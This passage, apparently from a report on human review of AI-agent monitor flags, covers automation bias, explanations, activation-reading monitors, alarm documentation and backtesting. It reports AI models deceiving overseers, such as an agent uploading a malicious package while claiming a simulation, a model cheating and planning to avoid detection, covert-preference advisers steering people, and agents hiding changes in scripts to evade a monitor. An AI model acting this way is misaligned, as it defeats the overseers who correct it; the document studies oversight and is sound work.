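A reviewer of flags about AI agents would need the same kind of independent evidence. The reviewer would need to see the agent's task, its permissions, and the computers' logs of its commands and their results, rather than the agent's or the monitor's summary. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package while writing that it was in a simulation, a record of the connection to the public repository would have contradicted that claim. Reviewers would also need practice at judging transcripts without a score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, so reviewers who have only worked with a monitor may be worse at correcting it than Allegheny's workers were.

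### Following an agent's covert preference

Independent access to the data is not always enough. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts a dataset and the coding agent Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate whether an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

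In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts faced four analytical choices on the way to a final recommendation. Each had two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flips.

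They chose the option the agent favoured, which was set by a coin flip, 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched the coin half the time, so the coin in effect determined about 72% of the choices. The coin's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

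When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A reviewer's written reasons for acting on a flag may therefore restate the monitor's reasons.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, often before the analyst had one. Even when analysts already had a view, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed. Experience did not reliably protect them, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report. But *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that observed 20 professionals using an AI agent, found that experts more often examined the agent's work closely.

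The trial tested recommendations, not flags. Because both options were defensible, following the agent was not an error, so the trial can't show how often people would accept a false flag. Trusting the agent may even have been reasonable, since IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it. The trial also used only one task, the agent had instructions to take a side, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

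Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, this one with a right answer. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on everyday financial and emotional decisions. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Those advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

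People do not always follow an AI adviser they trust, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, but neither kind changed how they donated money. Asking reviewers whether they trust a monitor is therefore a poor way to find out whether they follow it.

### What predicts trust or dismissal

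The table combines these results with those from the alarm experiments described earlier. "Measured" means that a study tested the condition, though no study used flags about AI misbehaviour.

| Condition | Likely response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most flags are correct | Acting without checking | Measured in Manzey and colleagues' alarm experiments |
| Most flags are false and reviewers cannot check them | Dismissal by many reviewers, though not all | Measured in the same experiments |
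| Reviewers have independent evidence and time to use it | Following correct flags more than false ones | Measured with alarms; inferred as the cause in Allegheny County |
| Reviewers feel that the monitor has taken over responsibility | Acting without checking | Measured only as a correlation |
| The monitor gives its view before reviewers form their own | Acting without checking | Inferred from the Anthropic trial, which did not vary the order |
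| The system acts unless someone objects | False flags stand | Seen in Michigan; inferred as a cause |
| Someone else bears the harm from false flags | Acting without checking | Inferred from Michigan and Detroit |

Lack of time seems to strengthen whichever habit the monitor's record encourages, as it did when Manzey and colleagues gave students an extra task.

A team that dismisses its monitor's flags could start trusting them without checking as the monitor improves. If better filtering raised the share of correct flags from 1% to 90%, reviewers would probably start acting on most of them and might stop opening the transcripts. One flag in ten would still be false, and the reviewers would have less practice at recognising false flags.

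## Whether giving reasons for a flag changes the response

The argument for giving reasons is that people dismiss flags they cannot understand. With a reason, they would understand a flag, act on it if it were correct and reject it if it were false. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, reports that in security work, people generally see the lack of explanation as a weakness of machine learning, and that this has led researchers to develop ways of explaining its outputs.

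Each step of the argument could fail. People might dismiss flags because they have no time, even if they understand them. A reason might be untrue, or too technical for the reader. It might also persuade people just as well when the flag is wrong as when it is right.

### Three radiology departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had a neural-network tool that had good published results but gave no reasons for its output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's, and the two disagreed in most of the cases observed.

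| Department | What the tool showed | What radiologists could check it against | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | A circle around a suspicious spot | Detailed CT scans they could scroll through and adjust, and earlier scans | Examined the spot, then accepted or rejected the result |
| Breast (breast cancer) | A shape around a suspicious spot | X-ray images from two angles, earlier images and sometimes ultrasound | A brief look, then dismissal |
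| Children's (bone age) | An age, such as 11 years 8 months | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Another look at the same X-ray, rarely followed by a change of mind |

Radiologists in all three departments complained that they could not tell why the tool had given its result. That alone does not explain why some dismissed the results, because the chest radiologists had the same complaint and still checked theirs. They zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring images and looked up earlier scans. One of them examined three spots that the tool had marked and he had not, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He did not learn why the tool had picked them, but he could judge for himself whether each one was a growth.

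The breast radiologists also had images to check, but they each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. After years of unhelpful marks, most of them were convinced the tool added nothing. The chest radiologists were busy too, but believed their tool sometimes caught growths they had missed. In the children's department, radiologists had only one X-ray to go back to, and the tool gave ages in months while their textbook gave them in one-year steps.

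Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether radiologists investigated a result depended on how much the tool could reduce their uncertainty, how much time they had, and how informative their other images were. The departments differed in several of these ways at once, so the study can't show which mattered most.

The lack of reasons still left radiologists less sure of their own judgement, and in the children's department a reason might have settled some disagreements. Two radiologists there wondered whether the tool was looking at the wrist bones, and one said that if so, they might disagree with its result. Software can map the parts of an X-ray that most affected such a result, but the hospital had not installed this feature. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations may enable people to use AI results but do not guarantee that they will, because reading an explanation also takes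 time and willingness.

The study doesn't show which department made the best decisions, because the researchers had no long-term patient outcomes. The chest radiologists may have accepted some false marks, and the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of theirs.

### An unexplained monitor that doctors used

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor that its developers deliberately left unexplained. Sepsis Watch checks adult patients in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It gives each patient a risk score every hour, and those above 60% appear in red on a tablet. About 20% of flags at that level are correct. By the earlier formula, such a flag is worth acting on if a missed case is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary response, and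 here the response was only a phone call.

The developers didn't explain the scores because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, hospitals treat it in a standard way whatever its cause, and no user could follow the model's whole calculation. They also pointed out that doctors rely on blood tests without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the results, as long as they know how often the tests are right.

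The developers of Sepsis Watch focused on the procedure around the monitor. An earlier warning system at the hospital had shown more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. Sepsis Watch sent its flags to a small team of specialist nurses, who phoned the emergency doctor in charge of the patient. The doctor made the diagnosis, and the nurse could not clear a flag until the two had spoken. The developers also ran the system silently for three months before launch, showed staff cases it had caught and cases it had missed, and discussed turning it off if it did not improve care.

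The nurses then began reading the patient's record before phoning the doctor, a step the designers had not planned. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) includes one nurse's description of a typical call. The nurse tells the doctor that the patient is at high risk, came in with a cough, and has already had a lactate test and antibiotics, then asks whether the doctor is thinking of sepsis.

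So the doctor did get some evidence with the flag, from the nurse instead of the monitor. Sendak and colleagues accept that this matters, and conclude that a model's outputs do not need explanations but clinical decisions do, and that it takes a lot of work to get from one to the other. Sepsis Watch is good evidence that a hospital can use an unexplained monitor, but much weaker evidence that doctors will act on an unexplained flag, because they seldom got one.

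Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses liked the monitor and thought it accurate, but the doctors trusted it less. Some doctors asked why it rated a patient who did not look septic as high-risk, and the nurses could not tell them. Nurses also felt uncomfortable judging a patient on little information, so they often waited for more to appear in the record before they phoned. The model is meant to predict sepsis up to four hours ahead, and waiting uses up some of that time. Even doctors who distrusted a flag said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

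These interviews can't show how well the doctors told correct flags from false ones. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design the system, and its developers co-wrote both papers. It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the old pop-ups came from the phone calls, since the hospital changed the model and the way flags were delivered at the same time.

### When the flag repeats what the reviewer already knows

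One of the Duke doctors had worked out an explanation without help. Whenever this doctor ordered blood cultures, which test for infection, a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour later. The doctor concluded that the model gave the cultures too much weight.

If that was right, the flag mostly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. Suppose the monitor flags every patient with a culture order because of the order, and 20% of those patients turn out to have sepsis. The flag then has a positive predictive value of 20%, but a doctor who already knows about the order learns nothing from it. If the doctor treats the flag as a second opinion, they count the order twice.

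This weakens the comparison with blood tests. A blood test usually measures something the doctor does not know yet, while a risk score combines facts the doctor may have already weighed. Knowing which facts raised the score would help the doctor judge how much of it is new information. The same problem could affect flags about AI agents. If a monitor scores a transcript highly because the agent's user complained, a reviewer who is reading the transcript because of that complaint should not take the score as confirmation.

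The doctor's theory may also have been wrong, and the nurses could not have corrected it. The radiologists who argued about wrist bones were in the same position. Reviewers who aren't given a reason for a flag may make one up and then judge the monitor by it, which is an argument for giving them even a rough reason, as long as it is true.

A reason also has to suit the person who gets it. The nurses and doctors at Duke said they lacked the knowledge to assess a machine-learning model, so a list of the model's inputs and their weights might not have helped them much, but a sentence such as "the score rose after the culture order" probably would have.

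*Critical Engagement* (2025) makes a different case for explaining medical AI. It argues that doctors who understand how a model reached its recommendation can question it, decide whether to change their own judgement, and become better at their work. The argument is ethical and doesn't show that explanations have these effects. But if they do, an organisation that measured only the decisions on each flag would miss some of the benefit.

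### More agreement without better judgement

Reviewers who get a reason for a flag and understand it may still be no better at telling correct flags from false ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with tasks from three datasets and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

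Invented figures show how this can happen. Imagine that a team reviews 100 correct flags and 100 false ones.

| What comes with the flag | Correct flags acted on | False flags acted on | Right decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 30 | 140 |
| A reason that persuades | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| A reason that helps people check | 80 | 20 | 160 |

The persuasive reason only makes the team more likely to follow a flag, whether or not the flag is correct. Both kinds of reason would therefore seem to work equally well if only the correct flags were examined.

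When correct flags are rare, getting reviewers to act on more flags causes many more needless stoppages. The monitor in the worked example raised 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. If a persuasive reason made reviewers act on an extra tenth of each, they would stop nine more real problems and about 1,000 more pieces of harmless work. That is worthwhile only if missing a problem is more than about 111 times as bad as stopping harmless work, which is also the break-even point for acting on every flag without checking it.

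Bansal and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies found that explanations helped. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working either alone or with the AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise their score, including an explanation with no useful content. To find out whether an explanation improves judgement, researchers need to see what people do when the AI is wrong.

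The participants were doing ordinary decision tasks, not reviewing flags about misbehaviour, and a trained reviewer might be harder to persuade. But explanations could plausibly sway both groups for the same reason. An explanation usually presents the case for the AI's answer, and even a wrong answer often has some points in its favour. A reader who sees only that case and can't quickly test it will tend to move towards the answer.

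### Explanations that are cheap to check

According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), most earlier experiments had failed to show that explanations reduce over-reliance, meaning agreement with an AI that is wrong. Researchers had reduced it with "cognitive forcing functions", which make people engage with an explanation before they go on. The paper reports evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance without being forced on people. Whether they do depends on how much mental effort it takes to do the task and to check the explanation.

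This fits the earlier calculation, in which checking a flag is better than acting on it at once only if the burden of checking is smaller than the average loss from needless stoppages. An explanation can change people's behaviour by reducing that burden.

Suppose a monitor's flags are right 90% of the time and a needless stoppage wastes five hours of someone's work. Trusting a flag without checking it then wastes 30 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the reviewer has to read a long transcript for two hours, it makes sense to skip the check and trust the flag. A check might take only five minutes, and so be worthwhile, if the screen shows the one command that matters beside the log entry that proves what it did. Reasons that don't say where in the transcript to look still leave the reviewer with two hours of reading.

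Quick checks would also help with flags that nobody examines. One person would need about ten years to check the 10,089 flags in the worked example at two hours each, but about 21 weeks at five minutes each.

This account explains much of what happened in the radiology departments. The tools for lung and breast cancer gave no reasons, but both marked a place to look, which makes checking easier. The breast radiologists had less than three minutes for each patient and little faith in the tool, and they seem to have found even that check not worth the time. The bone-age tool marked nothing, so checking it meant doing the whole task again.

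### Reasons written by language models

Many monitors of AI agents are language models, which can easily write a fluent reason for almost any verdict, so a reviewer can no longer take a well-argued paragraph as a sign of careful investigation.

An RT Medical blog post about a medical imaging study reports that a language model's explanations helped readers who could criticise them and harmed those who could not. Results were worst when readers with little expertise saw a persuasive rationale. The post recommends that readers record their own view before consulting the model, because this preserved their confidence, which the study found protective. It also recommends training junior doctors to appraise a model's output as they would a journal article. This second-hand account deserves less weight than the experiments themselves, but it is consistent with what Bansal and colleagues found.

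In the Anthropic trial described in the previous section, most analysts repeated the agent's arguments as their own, which also gives some support. But every analyst worked with an agent that argued for its recommendations, so the trial can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a bare recommendation.

Recording one's own view first protects people from accepting false flags, but it might also make it easier to dismiss correct ones. All the radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study recorded their view first, and in two of the three departments they then mostly kept to it. It might help reviewers to also write down what evidence would change their mind, although none of these studies tested that.

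The reason a language model gives for a flag may also misdescribe how it reached the verdict. This matters less if the reason includes a claim about the transcript that the reviewer can check. If the reason is that an agent deleted a file, the reviewer can look in the log to see whether it did, even if something else produced the score. If the reason is that the agent "seems evasive", the reviewer has little to check, so it matters much more whether the explanation is accurate.

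### One flagged transcript

"Explanation" can mean several things that would help a reviewer in different ways. A reason states why the monitor raised the flag. A pointer shows where to find evidence for checking the flag. A general account describes what the monitor looks for and how often it is right, and is the same for every flag.

The coding agent from the first section fixed a bug and then ran the company's production pipeline without being asked. Suppose a monitor scores the transcript 7 out of 10. The details below are invented.

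| What the reviewer gets | What it might contain | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 7 out of 10 | Guess, or read the whole transcript |
| Reason | The agent ran the production pipeline, which the user had not requested | Decide whether this would be serious if it were true |
| Pointer | The user's request at message 1, the command at message 31, and the pipeline's own log for that minute | Find out whether it is true |
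| General account | The monitor looks for actions beyond the task; 12 of the last 100 flags at this score were correct; it often mistakes test copies for live systems | Decide how much time the flag deserves |

Suppose the flag is false because the command ran on a test copy of the pipeline. The monitor could still give the same reason, since its explanation repeats the mistake in its score. A reviewer who gets only the reason would probably act on it. The pointer leads to a log that shows no activity on the live system. The general account doesn't show whether this flag is false, but the reviewer learns from it that the monitor can make this mistake.

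A general account of the model is the least useful on its own. If 12 flags in 100 are correct, a reviewer can use it to judge whether the flags are worth checking as a group, but not which 12 to act on. Sepsis Watch gave staff this kind of information, and the nurses then found evidence about the particular patient.

Pointers have weaknesses too. If a pointer leads to an innocent passage, the reviewer may dismiss a correct flag more confidently than if they had seen only the score. A pointer can also leave out context. If the user gave permission at message 12 to run the pipeline, a reviewer who reads only messages 1 and 31 will wrongly blame the agent. And some misbehaviour, such as failing to run a test the agent was told to run, leaves no passage to point to. In that case the monitor would have to point to the instruction and list where it looked for the test.

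If a screen has room for only one of these, the pointer is probably best for reviewers who have time to use it. A reason then helps them see what to look for. This is an inference from studies in other fields, none of which compared the three on flags about AI agents.

### Translating a model's internal activity into words

Some monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic is putting more work into them because, as models improve, more of their thinking may happen without appearing in their written reasoning, so monitors that read only the text could miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

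A flag from such a monitor is hard to explain because it is based on an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in the text. Reviewers can't read that list, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate it into ordinary sentences.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers:

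h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction, ĥ, as close as possible to h. If a description omitted something important about the activation, the reconstructor would have trouble recovering it, so training should lead the descriptions to carry more of the information in h. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions did become more informative during training.

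But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Suppose an activation represents worry about being caught, and the verbalizer writes that the model is worried about being caught by a teacher. If mentioning the teacher doesn't make the reconstruction worse, nothing in the training removes the mistake. The two copies could also come to share a meaning for a phrase that differs from what a human reader would understand.

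The translations have still been useful to investigators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the translation showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the translations helped researchers find the training data responsible, which they could then examine directly.

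These cases don't show how often a translation is wrong. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, warns that many monitoring techniques of all kinds are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

A translation gives a reviewer a reason for a flag but doesn't point them to the evidence for it. Suppose the flag on the coding agent came with the sentence "The model knows this will change live data and hopes nobody notices." If true, that would be very useful, because the reviewer can see from the log what the agent did but not whether it meant to. The reviewer can't check the sentence against the list of numbers it translates, but they can check its implications, such as whether the agent left the pipeline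 run out of its final report. An omission would support the translation without proving it, since an agent may leave something out by accident.

Such a sentence also reads like a confession, so people might find it much more persuasive than a score of 7. Bansal and colleagues' result suggests it could persuade them even when it is wrong. The auditing benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used tested AI agents equipped with translations, so it doesn't show how human reviewers respond to them. In their own case studies, the researchers confirmed conclusions drawn from translations with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A reviewer with ten minutes for each flag could rarely run such checks.

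## Written documentation of what a monitor looks for

People write standing documentation before the monitor raises any flags of a given kind, and it applies to all of them, whereas a reason attached to a flag covers only that one. For the coding agent that ran the production pipeline, the documentation would define what counts as going beyond the task, list the monitor's common mistakes and set out how the reviewer should respond.

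Reviewers can use the documentation to decide what to do with a flag, and auditors can compare it with what the monitor and the reviewers actually did. It also helps people defend a decision to stop work. If a reviewer halts a colleague's release over a false flag, the reviewer can point to a response that the organisation agreed in advance. That could matter a good deal when reviewers would otherwise dismiss flags to avoid blame for needless stoppages.

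### Alarms that require a response

Refineries and chemical plants have the most developed practice of documenting what their monitors look for. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published a standard for managing plant alarms, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. ISA also helped turn it into an international standard, IEC 62682, whose current edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

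ISA's *Alarm Management Questions That Everyone Asks* defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". In alarm rationalisation, a team checks every alarm in the plant against that definition. If an alarm doesn't require the operator to act, the team removes it or turns it into a less intrusive notice. For the alarms that remain, IEC 62682 requires the team to identify the probable cause, the recommended action and the consequence of doing nothing, according to ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries*. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) adds the time the operator has to respond to this list.

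In an invented example, the documentation for a tank's high-level alarm lists a stuck outlet valve as the probable cause, an overflow as the consequence, and closing the inlet by hand as the response. It gives the operator ten minutes to respond. If walking to the inlet and closing it takes 15 minutes, the alarm can't prevent the overflow, and the engineers need to make it sound at a lower level. They might never have noticed this without writing the times down. A backup pump starting as planned requires no response, so it should be recorded in a log instead of setting off an alarm.

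Many flags about AI agents would probably fail this test. If a monitor flags a transcript because the agent "seems evasive", it may be hard to name anything the reviewer should do. But an organisation should be slower than a chemical plant to delete such flags, because it may not have worked out the right response yet. It could keep them in a searchable record without sending them to reviewers.

### What banks have to write down

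New York's Part 504 governs how banks and some other financial firms monitor transactions for money laundering. A bank's monitor typically runs detection scenarios, such as several cash deposits just under $10,000 in one week. The rule requires banks to document their current scenarios and the "underlying assumptions, parameters, and thresholds". Banks must also set out how staff investigate alerts, who decides which ones lead to a report and how staff record the decision. By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must submit a finding that the bank complies. Part 504 was still in the state's code in March 2025.

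A *redline of proposed vs final rule* shows that the state's draft called for "easily understandable documentation", and that the final version dropped "easily understandable". The rule requires periodic training for everyone involved, but a bank could probably still comply with a document that satisfies an examiner and is of little use to the people who review alerts.

Federal guidance is weaker. In April 2026, three banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models, along with a 2021 statement on applying it to anti-money-laundering systems. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. It describes documentation as helpful and covers it in only a short paragraph.

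The guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to judge it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. The last condition is easy to neglect, but challengers without that standing are like the advisory reviewers in the first section, who could record a rejection but not stop anything.

The guidance also excludes many monitors. It covers statistical models that score customers for risk, but not simple fixed rules, such as a limit on the size of a payment, or generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that reads transcripts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. Under the guidance, banks should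 for now apply their own risk management to whatever it doesn't cover.

### A label for Sepsis Watch

The developers of Sepsis Watch did not explain its individual scores, but they did describe the model as a whole. In 2020 Sendak and colleagues proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, with Sepsis Watch as the example. The label covers what the model predicts and for which patients, how well it performed in tests, and how to use it. It also has warnings, for example that clinicians should not use Sepsis Watch in intensive care without further evaluation or expect it to explain a high score.

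This label could not have helped the nurses explain to doctors why a particular patient had a high score, but the doctors could have learned from it in advance that the model does not provide such explanations. Sendak and colleagues proposed the label but did not test whether clinicians who read it made better decisions.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this documentation for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring, policing and public benefits. Under Article 13, the company that provides a system must give its users instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and the arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the company must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation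 bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

Article 14 also requires two people to separately verify certain facial-recognition matches before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This rule might not have prevented the arrest of Robert Williams, because the contractor who checked the match made the same mistake as the software.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital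 Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

A monitor that only checks a company's own coding agents isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties probably don't apply to it. They might apply if the monitor also tracked the behaviour of the employees who use the agents.

### An entry for one kind of flag

The invented entry below applies these practices to the coding agent example. It expands on the previous section's brief, general description of the agent's monitor.

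| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour sought | The agent changes a live system when neither the user nor the task called for it |
| Evidence used | The user's messages, the agent's commands and their results. The monitor does not see the live system's own logs |
| Threshold | A severity score of 7 or more out of 10 |
| Known false alarms | 88 of the last 100 flags. In 60 of them, the agent had changed a test copy |
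| Known gaps | Changes made by a script whose contents are not in the transcript |
| Severity | High, because staff often cannot fully undo the change |
| Required response | Pause the agent within 15 minutes and check the live system's logs. Resume if they show no unauthorised change, and record the flag as false |
| Owner | A named engineer, who revises the entry every three months and whenever the monitor changes |

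The line on false alarms is probably the most useful for reviewers. Before they look into a flag, it has a 12% chance of being correct. If they find that the agent only touched a test copy, they can dismiss the flag. If they rule that out, the flag belongs with the other 40, of which 12 were correct, so its chance of being correct rises to 30%. Unlike the overall share of correct flags, a description of the usual mistakes lets reviewers separate flags in this way, as long as they can check whether it fits.

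The documentation could also give reviewers an excuse to dismiss correct flags. A reviewer who had read that most false alarms involve test copies might have believed Claude Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. The entry therefore directs reviewers to the live system's logs rather than having them judge from the transcript.

A required response will make reviewers act on more false flags as well as more correct ones, so the benefit has to justify the extra interruptions. If 12% of flags are correct, acting on every flag is better than dismissing every flag when missing a real problem is more than about seven times as bad as a needless interruption. A short pause easily meets that condition when it might prevent damage to live data, but cancelling the agent's whole task might not.

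Reviewers can tell the owner when the entry is wrong. Without an owner, an entry would probably go out of date, just as old exclusions pile up in security tools.

### Whether documentation changes what reviewers do

Accounts of alarm rationalisation often report how many alarms a plant removed. *Specialty Chemical Producer Executes Successful DIY Alarm Rationalization*, a case study from exida, which sells software for the job, describes a plant that cut its enabled alarms from 17,188 to 4,773. The share given the highest priority fell from 85.5% to 5.6%, which implies a drop from about 14,700 top-priority alarms to about 270. This looks like a real improvement, because operators could hardly have used the old priorities to decide what to do first. But these figures don't show whether operators then responded faster or more accurately.

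The industry's usual measures have the same limitation. IEC's list includes average and peak alarm rates, alarm floods and alarms that stay on for a long time. A plant could improve all of these by deleting alarms that operators need. In *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues (2021) warn of such excessive reduction and report that only a small fraction of standards and guidelines take operators' actions into account. They compared one refinery unit's alarms before and after rationalisation by how informative they were and whether operators could act on them. This is more useful than a count, but it still rates the alarms rather than the operators' decisions.

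A simulator experiment came closer to measuring what operators do. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes how 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled the failure of a large compressor. They also had to find a valve that was open although their screens showed it as closed. In some runs they got about 250 alarms. In others, software that adapted the alarms to the state of the plant cut these to about five. The researchers also varied whether another program carried out most of the routine steps for the operators.

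The researchers recorded how much gas the plant burned off between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the fault. They held the plant's feed rate constant, so the amount partly reflects how long the operator took. With five alarms instead of 250, operators reported a much lower workload, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas. Automating the routine steps reduced both the workload and the amount of gas burned off.

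The article nevertheless concludes that the two techniques together cut response time, workload and flaring (the burning of excess gas) by 35–70%. The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), reports that alarm design significantly affected workload and performance. It tested the two outcomes together, and such a test can give a significant result when only one of them changes. A lower workload is the only benefit attributed specifically to smart alarms in its list of main findings.

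With only 11 operators, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on performance. The operators also knew that a valve would fail, so they may have looked for it regardless of the alarms. In a real emergency, where nobody expects a second fault, 245 fewer distractions might help more.

None of this evidence tests documentation directly. The simulator runs differed in how many alarms operators saw, not in how those alarms were documented. ProcessOnline, a trade publication, states that operators respond more consistently when they have the cause, consequence and action to hand, and that this helps inexperienced staff. That is plausible, but consistent responses can still be wrong. A proper test would give two groups of reviewers the same mix of correct and false flags, but give only one group the written entries. No such study seems to have been published, for plant alarms or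 for flags about AI agents.

Documentation also can't help reviewers who never open it. The plant in exida's case study dealt with this by showing each alarm's cause, consequence and corrective action on the operator's screen when the alarm went off. An AI company could do the same with the entry above and record whether reviewers opened it.

### Monitors with no rule to write down

One objection is that written documentation suits fixed rules but not monitors that learn from data. A bank can write down that its monitor flags five deposits made within a week, but a neural network doesn't store its criteria as written rules, and a reviewer would learn nothing from a list of its millions of parameters.

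The objection applies to only part of the entry, because people can still record what they want a learned monitor to find, what it reads, which mistakes it has made and what reviewers should do, as the Sepsis Watch label shows. If the monitor is a language model, its written instructions also record what its designers asked for. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the Federal Reserve suggests comparing them with other models or using measures of interpretability.

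The entry for a learned monitor is less reliable than the entry for a fixed rule, which does what its text states, apart from bugs. It is a hypothesis about how the monitor behaves, and it can become false without anyone editing it, for example when a supplier updates the underlying model. The number of false alarms in the sample entry would then describe the old version, so someone has to test the monitor again after each change.

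### Keeping the entry from the monitored agent

The other objection is that written monitor logic could help an agent avoid detection. For example, an agent that knew the sample entry could hide a change to a live system inside a script. This is a serious worry for AI companies. Anthropic already omits such details from public documents, but AI companies' agents often have access to internal files too.

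However, an organization can document a monitor without publishing the documentation. Part 504 requires banks to document their detection logic for internal use and for state examiners, not for customers. An AI company could similarly keep its entries where its agents can't read them, and check the access logs to confirm that no agent has.

Some lines of the entry would also help an agent evade the monitor more than others. The rule against changing live systems without permission would help little, and the company presumably wants the agent to know it anyway. The threshold and the known gaps would help much more, so fewer people should see them. But reviewers who don't know about the gaps may assume that all is well whenever the monitor raises no flag. In the sample entry, a reviewer who didn't know about the gap would have no reason to open the script.

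## Testing a monitor on past cases

A monitor's documentation is only as reliable as its figures, so someone has to measure how many real problems the monitor catches and how many of its flags are false. The quickest way is usually a backtest, in which a team runs the monitor on past cases with known outcomes.

### How a backtest works

Suppose a company wants to backtest the monitor that looks for coding agents changing live systems without permission. The numbers are invented.

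1. The team chooses past cases, such as all 50,000 transcripts from March. Staff have since confirmed that 40 of them contain an unauthorised change.
2. The team fixes the monitor, including its threshold of 7, before anyone sees the results.
3. The team runs the monitor on every transcript, giving it only the information it would have had at the time.
4. The team compares the flags with the outcomes. The monitor flags 30 of the 40 bad transcripts and 500 harmless ones, so it seems to catch 75% of the bad transcripts, and 5.7% of its flags are correct.
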